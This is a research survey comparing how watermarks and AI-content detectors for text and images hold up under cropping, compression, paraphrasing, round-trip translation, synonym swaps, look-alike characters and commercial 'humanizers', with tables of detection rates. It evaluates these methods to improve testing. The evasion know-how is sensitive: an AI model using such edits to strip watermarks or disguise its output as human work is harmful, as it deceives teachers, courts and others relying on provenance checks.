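StirMark was already using small geometric changes to attack copyright marks in 1997. *Practical Deep Dispersed Watermarking with Synchronization and Fusion* (2023) describes two early solutions. One added a reference pattern that let a decoder estimate how the picture had been altered. The other stored the message in a mathematical form that resists such changes. Both worked only against particular distortions, so later researchers turned to neural networks.

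*Geometric Image Synchronization with Deep Watermarking* (Fernandez, Souček and colleagues, 2025) presents SyncSeal, which adds a second faint signal on top of an existing watermark. A neural network uses this signal to estimate how the altered picture was cropped or rotated, and the software reverses the change before the usual decoder starts. Its developers found that SyncSeal let existing watermarks survive geometric changes that had previously defeated them.

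SyncSeal's benefit was less consistent in an independent test. *What Breaks Local Watermarks?* (Yao, Poór and colleagues, 2026) tested five schemes for watermarking a single object or region against 55 transformations. SyncSeal recovered part of what geometric changes had destroyed, but the gain varied widely by scheme and transformation. For MaskWM, the most robust of the five, SyncSeal improved recovery under several geometric changes but slightly reduced image quality, which was already the lowest of the five.

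Yao and colleagues also found that users can accidentally destroy a watermark without changing the image's geometry. When an AI editor replaced one part of a picture, it could destroy a watermark in another part, because the editor may slightly alter pixels outside the area the user selected. Removing a passerby from the background could thus erase the watermark on the main subject.

### The limits of a fixed list

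A benchmark can miss a watermark's weakness to operations it doesn't test. The 14 image operations that Kazempourradi and colleagues used don't include rotation. They recommend PixelSeal as the best balance of quality, robustness and efficiency, but it was only partly robust to rotation in WARP. VINE did well on W-Bench, which didn't reveal its weakness to the slight crop that Pleimling and colleagues later tried. WAVES included rotation and cropping but not a plain sideways shift, and WARP included one only after the contest winners had reported its effect on Tree-Ring.

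The average score also depends on the mix of operations, and it does not show how a watermark handles any one of them, such as cropping. TrustMark-Q, a TrustMark variant, recovered its exact message in about 85% of cases across the 14 operations. A scheme that always succeeded on 12 operations and always failed on two would score almost the same, and two of the crops did defeat TrustMark. The same watermark would score much lower if the list had more crops and nearly 100% if it had none.

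Once a list of test distortions is public, developers can also train on it, and a high score may then not indicate robustness to new distortions. Bistroń and Piotrowski propose labeling every test operation as used in training, a stronger or weaker version of one used in training, or entirely new. Many papers use only two labels, so a scheme trained on one amount of blur and tested on another can be described as robust to unseen distortions.

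Real pictures also go through several operations in a row. WARP includes two such sequences, one imitating a filtered upload to social media and the other a photograph of a screen. It acknowledges that other sequences, or attacks designed for one scheme, could give different results. A failure is easier to interpret than a pass because, as Yao and colleagues point out, if an operation not tuned to any scheme removes a watermark, an attacker can remove it without knowing how it works.

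## Tests of text watermarks under paraphrase and translation

Paraphrasing is less standardized than JPEG compression at quality 50, which does much the same thing in every laboratory. A paraphrase depends on the program that writes it, the instructions the program receives and how much it changes the text, so two studies can paraphrase text with the same watermark and get very different results. Within a single study, detection of the green-list watermark ranged from under 30% to 95% of paraphrased texts. The language model, the length of the text and the detection threshold also affect the result.

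### What the inventors tested

Some inventors of text watermarks tested rewording from the start. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (2023), by Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, introduced a watermark that ties each word choice to a secret sequence of random numbers. They tested it by replacing, inserting and deleting random tokens, and by translating texts into French and back, an example of an attack "we might encounter in the wild". They used two small models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, and reported the median p-value over 500 texts. The p-value is the probability that unmarked text would score at least as high. If the median is 0.01, a detector with a 1% false positive rate catches at least half of the texts but may miss almost half.

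The inventors of the green-list watermark tested it against paraphrasing in a follow-up paper, using tools that included DIPPER, a language model built for rewording. They set both of DIPPER's strength controls to 40, according to *WaterPool* (2024), a later watermarking paper that copied their setup.

Luan and colleagues reused the follow-up paper's instructions for GPT-3.5 Turbo and got lower AUROCs for the green-list scheme than its inventors had reported. At a nominal FPR of 1%, they detected the watermark from their own variant of the scheme in fewer than 10% of paraphrased texts, whether GPT-3.5 or the newer GPT-5.6 Luna did the paraphrasing. Replacing 30% of nouns, verbs and similar words with synonyms reduced detection much less, and most schemes still had a TPR above 85% if the text was long enough.

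### WaterPark

In *Watermark under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024) built a platform called WaterPark to compare 10 text watermarks under 12 attacks on three language models. They fixed the false positive rate at 1% so that detection rates are comparable across watermarks. In their main test, Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, wrote conclusions for research papers.

One of the schemes, Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, samples several candidates for each token from the language model and chooses one in a knockout tournament, using scores computed with a secret key. The detector recalculates the scores and averages them, and the average is higher for watermarked text than for unmarked text. The table gives the detection rates for SynthID-Text and five other schemes.

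| Scheme | Untouched | DIPPER at 20 | DIPPER at 40 | French and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 65.4% | 49.8% | 23.2% |
| Green-list | 99.3% | 66.7% | 48.5% | 22.2% |
| Unigram (one fixed green list) | 99.3% | 97.6% | 87.7% | 92.1% |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme | 99.9% | 90.5% | 73.8% | 97.8% |
| SIR (similar contexts get similar lists) | 97.8% | 40.0% | 30.0% | 0% |
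| UPV (a neural network does the detecting) | 40.0% | 20.0% | 8.0% | 24.0% |

Later papers often quote SynthID-Text's fall from 0.998 to 0.498 under moderate paraphrasing. The figures are correct, but they cover only one model writing one kind of text. WaterPark's comparison across three models omits SynthID-Text but shows that detection can vary widely with the model. After paraphrasing with DIPPER at 40, the green-list watermark was detected in 86% of web text from OPT-1.3B and 33% from Llama 3. Liang and colleagues suggest that Llama's word choices are more predictable, which leaves fewer opportunities to embed a watermark.

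Liang and colleagues also conclude that the schemes rank consistently across models, but their translation results contradict this. After a round trip through French, detection of Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme was 15% with OPT, 1% with Llama and 98% with Qwen. Among the schemes tested on all three models, it ranked second to last with OPT, last with Llama and first with Qwen. Detection of SIR was 82% with OPT, 10% with Llama and 0% with Qwen. Liang and colleagues attribute the weakness of Kuditipudi and colleagues' scheme to translations being shorter than the originals, which would fit the results for OPT and Llama but not Qwen.

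Unigram was the most robust watermark overall on Qwen. It uses the same green list at every position, so changing one word doesn't affect whether the next one counts as green. But a fixed list is easier for an attacker to work out. Unigram did worse on Llama, where detection fell to 63% after DIPPER paraphrasing at a setting of 40 and to 34% after translation.

The claim that one ChatGPT rewrite brings detection below 30% for every scheme also comes from WaterPark, and it is accurate for the schemes in that test. Liang and colleagues took 100 texts per scheme that the detector had already caught and asked ChatGPT to paraphrase them at a similar length. After a few more rounds, detection fell below 15% even for the more resilient schemes. But the paper doesn't name SynthID-Text in its description of this test, and it excludes SynthID-Text from its tests of stronger DIPPER settings and combined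 edits, so the 30% figure is weak evidence about that scheme.

Liang and colleagues place paraphrasing with ChatGPT outside their main threat model, because anyone with such a capable model could have it write unmarked text instead. That is reasonable for someone trying to evade detection. But Huo, Qu and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAMARK* that people often paraphrase AI drafts to suit a style or an audience, so they may rewrite a text heavily without intending to remove a watermark.

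The UPV row also needs caution, because WaterPark's poor result for UPV may reflect its setup more than the scheme. UPV's inventors suggested that its neural detector would help against paraphrasing, and WaterPark disputes this. However, WaterPark's version detected only 40% of untouched texts, while UPV detected at least 99% in Huo and colleagues' tests. Under their harsher rewriting, UPV also beat the green-list scheme in three of four settings.

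### Very short texts in a forensic test

Poor detection of untouched text is a bigger problem in Tamim and Khan's *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (July 2026), a study of whether watermark evidence would stand up in a US court. They tested the green-list scheme, Unigram and an open-source version of SynthID-Text, but not Google's deployed system, which may perform differently. They used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to rewrite each text up to 15 times and kept only the rewrites that stayed close in meaning.

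| | Green-list | Unigram | SynthID-Text (open-source version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched marked texts detected | 9 of 30 | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Untouched marked texts missed | 70% | 83% | 80% |
| Rewrites of detected texts that lost the mark | 100 of 100 | 41 of 41 | 58 of 59 |

The removal rates of 100%, 100% and 98.3% come from repeated rewrites of only 20 texts. Rewrites of the same text aren't independent, so counting texts is safer than counting rewrites. Even if every detected text lost its watermark, the true share of vulnerable texts could be as low as 72% for the green-list scheme (nine texts) and 55% for Unigram (five texts), by the same 5% calculation as for the case reports.

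The texts were only 50 tokens long, which probably explains both the missed watermarks and the near-total removal. Tamim and Khan used a z-score threshold of 4 for the two green-list schemes. If half the tokens in a 50-token text are green when chance would make a quarter green, the z-score is 4.08. The watermark then goes undetected if the score falls by just over 2%, which almost any rewording would cause.

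The SynthID-Text detector in this study returned "uncertain" when a score fell within 0.03 of the threshold, as happened with 24 of the 30 untouched marked texts. About 56 of the 58 rewrites counted as removals went from "detected" to "uncertain" rather than to "not watermarked". Lowering the threshold would catch more marked texts but also raise more false alarms, and the detector had already flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%).

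Tamim and Khan conclude that these detectors, as configured, don't meet the standard for court evidence. The conclusion is sound for texts this short, since the detectors missed most watermarked texts before anyone changed them. WaterPark gives better evidence of the effect of paraphrasing itself, because most of its detectors worked well on unaltered text.

### Translation, one way and there and back

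Studies of translation seem to conflict partly because some test one-way translation, which leaves the text in a new language, while others test round-trip translation, which returns it to the original language, often with some of the original phrases intact.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarks Survive Translation?*, tested one-way translation. They generated English texts with two language models and three watermarks (the green-list scheme, SIR and UW), then had GPT-3.5 translate them into Chinese, Japanese, French and German. Detection scores changed by 84% to 98% on average, mostly downward. The loss was no smaller for French and German than for Chinese and Japanese, although French and German share many words with English.

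This is expected from the design of a green-list watermark. The vocabulary is split at random, so "house" and its French translation "maison" fall on the same list only by chance. These three schemes would therefore have great difficulty meeting the EU marking duties, which PLMJ reads as covering translation.

Zhiwei He and colleagues also translated English requests into Chinese, got watermarked Chinese answers and translated those into English. The detection AUROC fell to 0.61 for the green-list scheme, 0.54 for UW and 0.67 for SIR, where 0.5 is chance. This weakened detection more than ordinary round-trip translation because the watermarked text was generated in Chinese, so there were no watermarked English phrases to survive. By a standard measure of overlap with reference answers, the answers were about as good as before or better, possibly because the model worked better in Chinese.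 The method requires only a translator and a language model that handles both languages, with no knowledge of the watermark.

Their proposed remedy, X-SIR, uses a bilingual dictionary to put a word and its translations on the same list. It raised the AUROC by an average of 0.22 over SIR against translation into Chinese or Japanese and against the Chinese route. It helped much less with French and German, because the model's vocabulary contained fewer whole words from those languages.

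The conflicting results for SynthID-Text are harder to explain, because both studies used round-trip translation (into another language and back). In WaterPark, the detection rate fell to 23% after a round trip through French. *Vaporizer* (Ng, Ngo and Chattopadhyay, 2026) reported that round trips through French, German and Spanish removed the watermark from only 2% to 3% of texts, making translation one of the weakest methods tested.

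Much of the gap probably comes from the threshold. Ng and colleagues counted a watermark as removed only when the text's score fell below 0.5. But unmarked texts in their test averaged 0.501, so about half of them would also count as watermarked. A false positive rate that high makes a watermark look very hard to remove.

The published averages and spreads allow a rough correction. If the scores follow bell curves, a false positive rate of 1% requires a threshold of about 0.522. The right-hand column estimates how many watermarked texts the detector would miss at that threshold.

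| Change to the text | Counted as removed (score below 0.5) | Estimated misses at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 1% |
| French and back | 3% | 38% |
| German and back | 2% | 38% |
| Spanish and back | 2% | 31% |
| Paraphrase by Pegasus | 14% | 34% |
| Deleting up to 10% of words | 3% | 81% |
| Replacing up to 30% of words with synonyms | 11% | 91% |

By this estimate, round-trip translation hides the watermark in about a third of texts. The exact share is uncertain because the threshold depends on the few highest-scoring unmarked texts. One of them scored 0.536, and setting the threshold at that score would miss roughly 65% to 78% of translated texts, close to WaterPark's 77%. Differences in translator, language model and text length could account for the rest of the gap.

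The correction also changes which methods look most effective. Pegasus, a paraphrasing model, had the highest reported removal rate because its scores varied widely and more of them fell below 0.5. At a false positive rate of 1%, replacing or deleting words would be far more effective. Synonym replacement also raised the number of grammatical errors from about 2 to 24 per text, whereas translation hardly changed it. Someone who wants readable text may therefore prefer translation, even though it removes fewer watermarks.

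The same correction affects Unigram, which Ng and colleagues rated the most resistant of the three schemes they tested. They counted its watermark as removed when the z-score fell below 0, and by that measure Pegasus removed it from 23% of texts. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would miss about 94% of the texts Pegasus paraphrased. The third scheme embeds a cryptographic signature in the text, and every method they tried removed it from every text.

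Huo and colleagues also tested SynthID-Text, fixing the false positive rate at 1% and using GPT-4.1-mini, a more capable model, to translate and paraphrase. Detection rates after round-trip translation ranged from 13% to 53% across two language models and two collections of text. Whether translation is a stronger attack than paraphrasing depends on the paraphraser. Translation reduced detection less than telling GPT-4.1-mini to avoid the original wording, but in WaterPark it reduced detection more than DIPPER at 40.

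### Marking meaning instead of words

A watermark might survive rewording if it marked what a sentence means instead of which words it uses. SemStamp, a 2023 scheme whose paper promises "paraphrastic robustness" in its title, works this way:

1. A program represents the meaning of each sentence as a point in a mathematical space, where sentences with similar meanings lie close together.
2. A secret key and the preceding sentence determine which regions of that space are "green".
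3. The language model drafts candidates for the next sentence until one falls in a green region.
4. The detector counts how many sentences fall in the green regions set by their predecessors.

Replacing a few words may leave a sentence in the same region. Rewriting a whole document can also reorder, merge or split sentences. This changes which sentence comes before each one, and therefore which regions the detector checks.

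Huo and colleagues designed SAMark to avoid this weakness by using the same green region for the whole text, so sentence order no longer matters. The language model drafts 64 candidates for each sentence, and the program keeps those in the green region. It favors candidates far from the region's edge, because a paraphrase usually shifts the meaning slightly and could push a borderline sentence out. In one test, this preference raised detection after harsh rewriting from 67% to 93%.

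The next table gives true positive rates at a 1% false positive rate after GPT-4.1-mini rewrote or translated whole texts. Each range covers two language models and two text collections. PMark is another scheme that puts its watermark in a text's meaning.

| Scheme | Untouched | Plain rewrite | Rewrite avoiding the original words | Translation and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green-list | 100% | 56–78% | 27–46% | 54–67% |
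| SynthID-Text | 99–100% | 24–44% | 10–25% | 13–53% |
| SemStamp | 95–97% | 29–50% | 17–40% | 55–64% |
| PMark | 96–98% | 24–52% | 28–58% | 45–77% |
| SAMark | 94–99% | 78–93% | 73–90% | 82–88% |

SemStamp did no better overall than the green-list scheme under either kind of rewriting, so marking meaning was not enough by itself to make a watermark more robust. SAMark's watermark remained detectable in most texts even when the paraphraser avoided the original words.

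SAMark's robustness requires the model to generate about 47 tokens for every token it keeps. Each token of finished text took about 0.22 seconds, compared with 0.04 for the green-list scheme. The difference in computation may be larger than the difference in time, because the two schemes ran on different software.

The effect on writing quality is less clear. Huo and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and describe SAMark's quality as competitive with unmarked text. When one language model wrote web text, the judge rated SAMark's version better in 82% of pairs and the unmarked version better in 5%. But when it ranked the output of all the methods together, it placed SAMark below unmarked text in that setting and in two of the other three. These results conflict, so at least one is a poor guide to quality, and no human readers compared the texts. SAMark also needs filters to limit repetition,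 which reduced the share of repeated four-word sequences from 29% to 5%.

All of SAMark's results come from its inventors, who chose the paraphraser and the instructions. SIR's inventors also reported that their scheme resisted paraphrasing and round-trip translation. When Liang and colleagues retested it on three language models, detection after translation ranged from 0% to 82%.

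## Tests of detectors of AI-made text and images

AI-content detectors rely on differences between AI and human work, such as the more predictable wording of AI text or the faint pixel patterns left by an image generator. An edit can weaken those differences, but it can also make human work look machine-made. Most tests of text detectors have checked only the first effect.

### Paraphrasing in 2023 and 2024

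Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, introduced DIPPER, a paraphraser that later watermark studies also used. They collected novels with more than one English translation, matched the translations paragraph by paragraph, and trained an 11-billion-parameter model to turn one version into the other. The user sets how many words DIPPER changes and how much it reorders the content. Krishna and colleagues ran each AI-generated text through DIPPER once and set every detector to a 1% false-positive rate (FPR).

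Their best-known result is for DetectGPT, which measures how much less probable a text becomes when a few words change. It caught 70.3% of texts by GPT-2 XL, a small early OpenAI model, but only 4.6% after the strongest rewording. Most of the other detectors caught few of the texts even before rewording. GPTZero, a commercial product, caught 13.9% of the originals, and OpenAI's own classifier, since withdrawn, caught 21.6%. DetectGPT caught none of GPT-3.5's continuations of Wikipedia passages, even before rewording. OpenAI's classifier caught 40.5% of GPT-3.5's answers to questions before rewording and 38.1% after. Paraphrasing defeated DetectGPT on GPT-2 XL's texts, but for larger models the main problem was that detectors missed AI text that had not been reworded.

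Krishna and colleagues also proposed a defense in which the AI provider stores everything its model writes and searches that archive for passages close in meaning to a suspect text. With 15 million stored passages and a 1% false positive rate, the search found 97.3% of paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of paraphrased Wikipedia passages. The theoretical limit on detectors that Sadasivan and colleagues derived does not apply, because the provider has the original to compare with. But the search covers only that provider's output and works poorly on texts much shorter than 50 tokens. Detection of paraphrased Wikipedia passages also fell from 90.0% to 80.4% as the archive grew from 1 million to 15 million passages.

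A year later, *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of more than six million AI texts from 11 language models. It tested 12 detectors against 11 edits, assuming an attacker with one attempt and no knowledge of the detector, which fits the definition of a simple transformation. It fixed the false positive rate at 5% for every detector except ZeroGPT, whose rate never fell below 16.9%.

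Paraphrasing with DIPPER had already stopped working against some detectors. Binoculars detected 79.6% of unedited texts and 80.3% of paraphrased ones, while the commercial detector Originality's rate rose from 85.0% to 96.7%. Replacing some letters with look-alike characters from other alphabets cut the detection rate to 37.7% for Binoculars and 9.3% for Originality, but lowered GPTZero's by only 0.3 points. Replacing words with synonyms cut Binoculars' rate to 43.5% but raised Originality's. An attacker who doesn't know which detector a school uses therefore can't be sure that a given edit will help.

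Detectors sometimes failed even on unedited text. Binoculars caught every news article that GPT-4 wrote by always choosing its most probable next word. It caught only 0.1% of those that Mistral, an open model, wrote by picking words at random according to their probabilities, with a penalty for repetition.

### The same edits on human text

Shill and Nandi applied RAID's edits to human texts as well as AI texts. They tested nine detectors on 720 AI texts and 1,440 human texts from RAID, and on the same number of each from DetectRL, a collection with different subjects and mostly different generators. They set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of the texts in one half of the unedited human set, and kept that threshold for every edit.

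Seven of the nine detectors measure how predictable a text is to a language model. Three of these are versions of Fast-DetectGPT, a faster successor to DetectGPT, each using a different language model. The other two detectors, RADAR and the RoBERTa classifier, were trained on labeled examples. The table gives the results on RAID.

| Detector | AI texts caught, untouched | After DIPPER | After synonyms | Human texts flagged after invisible characters |
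|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 74% | 68% | 30% | 62% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-Neo) | 69% | 59% | 22% | 2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2 XL) | 58% | 53% | 23% | 0% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (GPT-2) | 38% | 26% | 11% | 0% |
| Lastde | 41% | 18% | 9% | 10% |
| Log-likelihood | 21% | 6% | 9% | 98% |
| Log-rank | 23% | 7% | 9% | 81% |
| RADAR | 24% | 21% | 16% | 0% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 23% | 19% | 17% | 0% |

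All nine detectors caught fewer AI texts after DIPPER rewrote them, although AUROC rose for five (Binoculars, all three versions of Fast-DetectGPT and the RoBERTa classifier). The drop was small for Binoculars (95% confidence interval about 1 to 13 percentage points), but Lastde, log-likelihood and log-rank lost more than half their detections. On DetectRL, DIPPER instead increased the share of AI texts that five detectors caught, and Binoculars rose from 73% to 78%. Shill and Nandi attribute this to traces that DIPPER, itself a language model, adds to the text. One pass through DIPPER therefore no longer breaks the better detectors, though it still defeats some simpler ones.

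Those traces can also make detectors flag human writing as AI-generated. After DIPPER reworded the human texts from RAID, Binoculars flagged 14% of them and Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo flagged 20%. It is unclear whether these are false alarms, because DIPPER chose many of the words. Invisible characters are a cleaner test because they leave the original words unchanged. On DetectRL, the log-likelihood and log-rank detectors flagged all 1,440 human texts that contained invisible characters.

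Shill and Nandi also ran Fast-DetectGPT with the larger Falcon models that its reference software uses by default. It distinguished untouched human and AI texts more accurately than with GPT-Neo, but flagged 99.9% of human texts containing invisible characters as AI-written, instead of 2%. The same edit had the opposite effect on RADAR and the RoBERTa classifier, which caught none of the altered AI texts.

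A test that alters only AI text can make this harm look like an improvement. Suppose human texts score 0 on average and AI texts score 1. In Shill and Nandi's example, invisible characters added 2.3 to the human scores and 1.4 to the AI scores, which would bring the averages to 2.3 and 2.4. Altering both groups therefore shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.1, but altering only the AI texts widens it to 2.4, because the human average stays at 0.

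Editing human text does not reveal a rise in false alarms if the evaluator also resets the detector's threshold. DetectRL compared edited human texts with unedited AI texts but chose a new threshold for each edit, so its results could not show such a rise. Shill and Nandi examined 162 combinations of detector and edit across both collections. In 31 of them, altering only the AI text raised AUROC by a statistically significant amount. None of these gains remained significant when they altered both kinds of text.

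The test that produced the figures of 98% and 100% inserted invisible characters so densely that almost no three neighboring letters stayed together. A paragraph copied from a web page would probably contain only a few such characters, so the figures do not estimate how often detectors mistake human writing for AI-generated text.

### Cleaning the input

Software can undo edits that change only how a computer stores the text. Shill and Nandi's cleaning program strips invisible characters, collapses repeated spaces and replaces look-alike letters with ordinary ones using a table of 47 pairs. After cleaning, with thresholds unchanged, all nine detectors' detection rates were 99% to 100% of normal for text that had contained invisible characters, 86% to 103% for look-alike letters and 90% to 100% for extra spaces.

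Cleaning with a standard table of 1,861 look-alike characters altered 15% of untouched documents, compared with 3% for the short table, and made four of the nine detectors flag more untouched human texts. The short table covers almost all the letters used in RAID's edits, but an attacker could get past it by choosing other letters.

Creanga and Dinu (2026), in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification*, reported a similar result with a different RoBERTa detector. Replacing letters with look-alikes from other alphabets let 41% of AI texts escape detection. Ordinary Unicode normalization, which many programs already apply, made no difference because it doesn't convert letters between alphabets. Using a table of look-alikes to change the letters back cut the figure to 2%. GPTZero may already have cleaned its input in this way when Dugan and colleagues tested it, which would explain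 why look-alike letters hardly affected it.

### Edits that cleaning cannot undo

Synonym substitution changes the words, so no cleaning program can restore the original. It hurt the probability-based detectors most. These detectors rely on the fact that AI text consists largely of words to which a language model assigns high probability, and less likely synonyms make the text less predictable. Human text is less predictable to begin with, so its scores changed less. Binoculars scores moved toward "human" by 0.74 of the original gap between AI and human text for AI text, and by 0.30 for human text. Unlike invisible characters, synonyms did not cause detectors to label human text as AI-generated.

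The edited documents kept most of their meaning according to Shill and Nandi's similarity measure, which doesn't assess grammar. Ng and colleagues found grammatical errors after similar substitutions, and a teacher might notice such errors even if the detector didn't flag the essay.

Round-trip translation reduced detection more than DIPPER did. On DetectRL it cut the detection rate of Binoculars from 73% to 9% and that of Fast-DetectGPT with GPT-Neo from 65% to 7%. These results don't fit Shill and Nandi's conclusion that incidental paraphrasing has stopped working and only paraphrasers built for evasion still succeed. Anyone can run a text through a translation program without knowing anything about detectors. RADAR still caught 43% of the AI texts after translation, but it also flagged 37% of human texts translated the same way.

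Creanga and Dinu report far greater resistance. Their detector still caught 95% of AI texts after Mistral had rewritten them three times to sound more human, and it missed only 2% after translation through French and German. At the same threshold, however, it flagged 76.3% of human-written research abstracts. Rewriting one formal text as another is unlikely to evade a detector that flags most formal prose. At a threshold strict enough to flag no human abstracts, the detector caught only 1.2% of AI texts. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's AUROC of 1.000 for research abstracts, which would mean that some threshold perfectly separates human abstracts from AI ones. They are poor evidence that the detector would withstand rewriting at an acceptable FPR.

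Paraphrasers built for evasion still work. Shill and Nandi cite one trained by trial and error against detectors, which then caught an average of 0.1% of its paraphrased texts at a 1% false positive rate. They also cite a commercial "humanizer" that lowered Binoculars' F1 score, a combined measure of missed texts and false alarms, from 0.750 to 0.553. Both count as adaptive attacks, though using the humanizer takes no more skill than using a translation program.

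For eight of the nine detectors, which AI model wrote the text mattered more than any edit. Binoculars had a perfect AUROC of 1.000 on one set of ChatGPT texts but 0.430, worse than guessing, on texts from MPT, an older open model. Replacing words with synonyms lowered its AUROC by only 0.181 on average. Text length also mattered. RADAR flagged 61% of human texts as AI-made when they were cut to 50 words. Shill and Nandi's collections date from 2024, so detection rates may be different for today's models.

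### How image detectors came to recognize compression

Image detectors had a related fault in their training data. Researchers usually took real photographs from the web as JPEG files and saved AI images as PNG files, which lose no detail. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) lists six widely used collections with this difference. In one of the largest, GenImage, most real photographs had been saved at JPEG quality 96, while the AI images had no JPEG compression. A detector could score well by treating traces of JPEG compression as a sign of a real photograph.

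Grommelt and colleagues first compressed the AI images in the test set. Even at quality 95, a standard classifier trained on GenImage began to label many of them as real. Compression might have destroyed traces of AI generation, so they also compressed real portraits that had been stored without loss. A detector trained on GenImage's Midjourney pictures recognized 80% of the portraits as real before compression, 95% at quality 95 and 100% at quality 60. Real portraits have no traces of generation to destroy, so the detector must have been treating compression as evidence that an image was real.

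When such a detector fails on a compressed AI image, the failure shows that it was already testing partly for something other than AI generation. This still counts as a break, because the developers had claimed that it detected AI images.

Retraining with every image at JPEG quality 96 raised accuracy on images compressed at quality 95 from 54% to 67%, averaged over all pairs of training and test generators. Guessing would give 50%. At quality 60, accuracy rose only from 51% to 55%, so the difference in file formats explains only part of the weakness. Grommelt and colleagues also found that detectors had learned typical image sizes. After they matched both size and compression, average accuracy across generators rose from 72% to 83%, even though the classifier was trained on less than a quarter of the original data.

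Many developers randomly blur or compress the images they use to train detectors. Earlier research had shown that this makes detectors more robust, and Grommelt and colleagues think that part of the benefit comes from making real and AI-made images more alike. The two still differ, because a real photograph that was already a JPEG is compressed twice and an AI image only once.

The same difference in file formats can distort a robustness test. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) used 1,500 GenImage pictures to test detectors that need no training of their own. One detector's AUROC rose from 0.740 to 0.762 after heavy JPEG compression, as if compression made AI images easier to detect. When they first saved every picture at JPEG quality 95, the rise halved, and almost all of what remained came from a single generator, BigGAN. With a different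 image-comparison component, the same detector's AUROC fell from 0.835 to 0.775 after heavy compression. Swapping the component raised the AUROC by about 0.085, a bigger change than heavy compression caused in either version.

Other researchers have since corrected for the problem. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) compresses GenImage's AI images to match the real ones. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) separates results for collections with compressed real photographs from results for those without. *So-Fake* (2025), a test built from social-media pictures, checks whether file format or resolution could explain its results. But the problem remains in *TextRich* (2026), a collection of AI-made posters, screenshots and similar images, where the AI images are PNG files and some of the real ones are JPEGs. JPEG compression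 did the most harm to its best detector, NPR, and the difference in formats may be part of the reason.

### Pictures that have been through real platforms

Dell'Anna, Montibeller and Boato (2025), in *TrueFake*, trained six detectors on images that had never been shared on social media. They also uploaded 60,000 real and AI images to Facebook, X and Telegram and downloaded them again. The table covers two generators that were in the training data, StyleGAN2, which makes faces, and Stable Diffusion XL, so unfamiliarity with the generator can't explain the drops in performance. Each pair of figures shows performance before and after the images were shared on Facebook, which caused the largest drops overall.

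| Detector | JPEG compression in training | StyleGAN2 faces caught | Stable Diffusion XL pictures caught | Real faces wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-D | Yes | 94% → 80% | 100% → 98% | 5% → 21% |
| R50-ND | Yes | 100% → 85% | 100% → 100% | 0% → 4% |
| R50-E2P | Yes | 99% → 66% | 99% → 96% | 4% → 26% |
| MISLNet | Yes | 100% → 72% | 99% → 97% | 1% → 59% |
| P2G | No | 93% → 2% | 100% → 97% | 1% → 0% |
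| NPR | No | 100% → 0% | 100% → 21% | 0% → 0% |

NPR relies on differences between neighboring pixels, which compression and resizing alter. X served as an unplanned control because it leaves pictures of up to 768 by 768 pixels unchanged. NPR's detection rate for the 512-pixel pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 stayed at 43% after they were uploaded to X but fell to 8% after they were uploaded to Facebook, so the drop came from Facebook's processing rather than from uploading itself.

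The four detectors trained with JPEG compression kept most of their ability to catch StyleGAN2 faces, and the other two lost nearly all of it. This suggests that such training helps but doesn't prove it, because the detectors also differ in design. P2G, which lacked that training, still caught 97% of the Stable Diffusion XL pictures. The robust detectors also mistook real images for AI-made ones, which Dell'Anna and colleagues could measure only because they shared real images too. MISLNet flagged 59% of real faces after they were shared on Facebook.

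Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, sent 10,000 real and 10,000 AI images through services such as WhatsApp, WeChat and Instagram two to six times. Separately, they recaptured the images by scanning or photographing a printout, or by photographing a screen or projection. They tested 17 detectors and 10 general-purpose AI models that can read images. The table gives the share of AI images that six of these systems detected.

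| Detector | Original | After repeated sharing | After printing or display and recapture |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 98% | 1% | 2% |
| Fusing | 87% | 7% | 31% |
| DIRE | 90% | 90% | 1% |
| DRCT | 94% | 93% | 64% |
| AIDE | 79% | 75% | 76% |
| GPT-4o (general-purpose) | 96% | 79% | 69% |

Of the 17 detectors, five lost more than half of their detections after images were shared, and eight did after images were recaptured. The first figure is more serious because sharing alters images without any intent to evade detection. DIRE compares a picture with a diffusion model's reconstruction of it, and its results show that a detector can withstand one kind of processing but fail on the other. AIDE was the most stable, but it wrongly flagged about 21% of the original real images.

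SAFE's accuracy on real images rose from 88% to 99% after the images were shared, because it labeled nearly every image as real. A detector that treated compression as evidence of a real photograph would do this. Li and colleagues trained most of the detectors on GenImage pictures, so the difference in file formats may have contributed. They report accuracy at only one decision threshold, so their results don't show how much accuracy a new threshold would recover.

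People also did worse on the processed pictures. But the accuracy of 192 volunteers on shared images rose by 11 to 13 percentage points after they saw two extra examples. Shared images therefore still contain some usable evidence of AI generation, even when a detector misses it.

### Image detectors in 2026

Developers now routinely report how well new detectors work on compressed, resized and blurred images. *Learning Continuous Source Responses For Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) tests five detectors, without retraining them or changing their decision rules, on images from AIGIBench, a collection with 20 sets of fully AI-generated images. The figures are balanced accuracy, the average of a detector's accuracy on real images and its accuracy on AI images, so random guessing gives 50%.

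| Detector | JPEG quality 100 | Quality 70 | Quality 50 | Quality 30 | Half size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 75% | 73% | 71% | 65% | 71% |
| DRCT | 73% | 71% | 68% | 65% | 63% |
| DDA | 85% | 77% | 74% | 71% | 75% |
| GAPL | 91% | 86% | 82% | 75% | 93% |
| CuRe | 93% | 93% | 92% | 90% | 92% |

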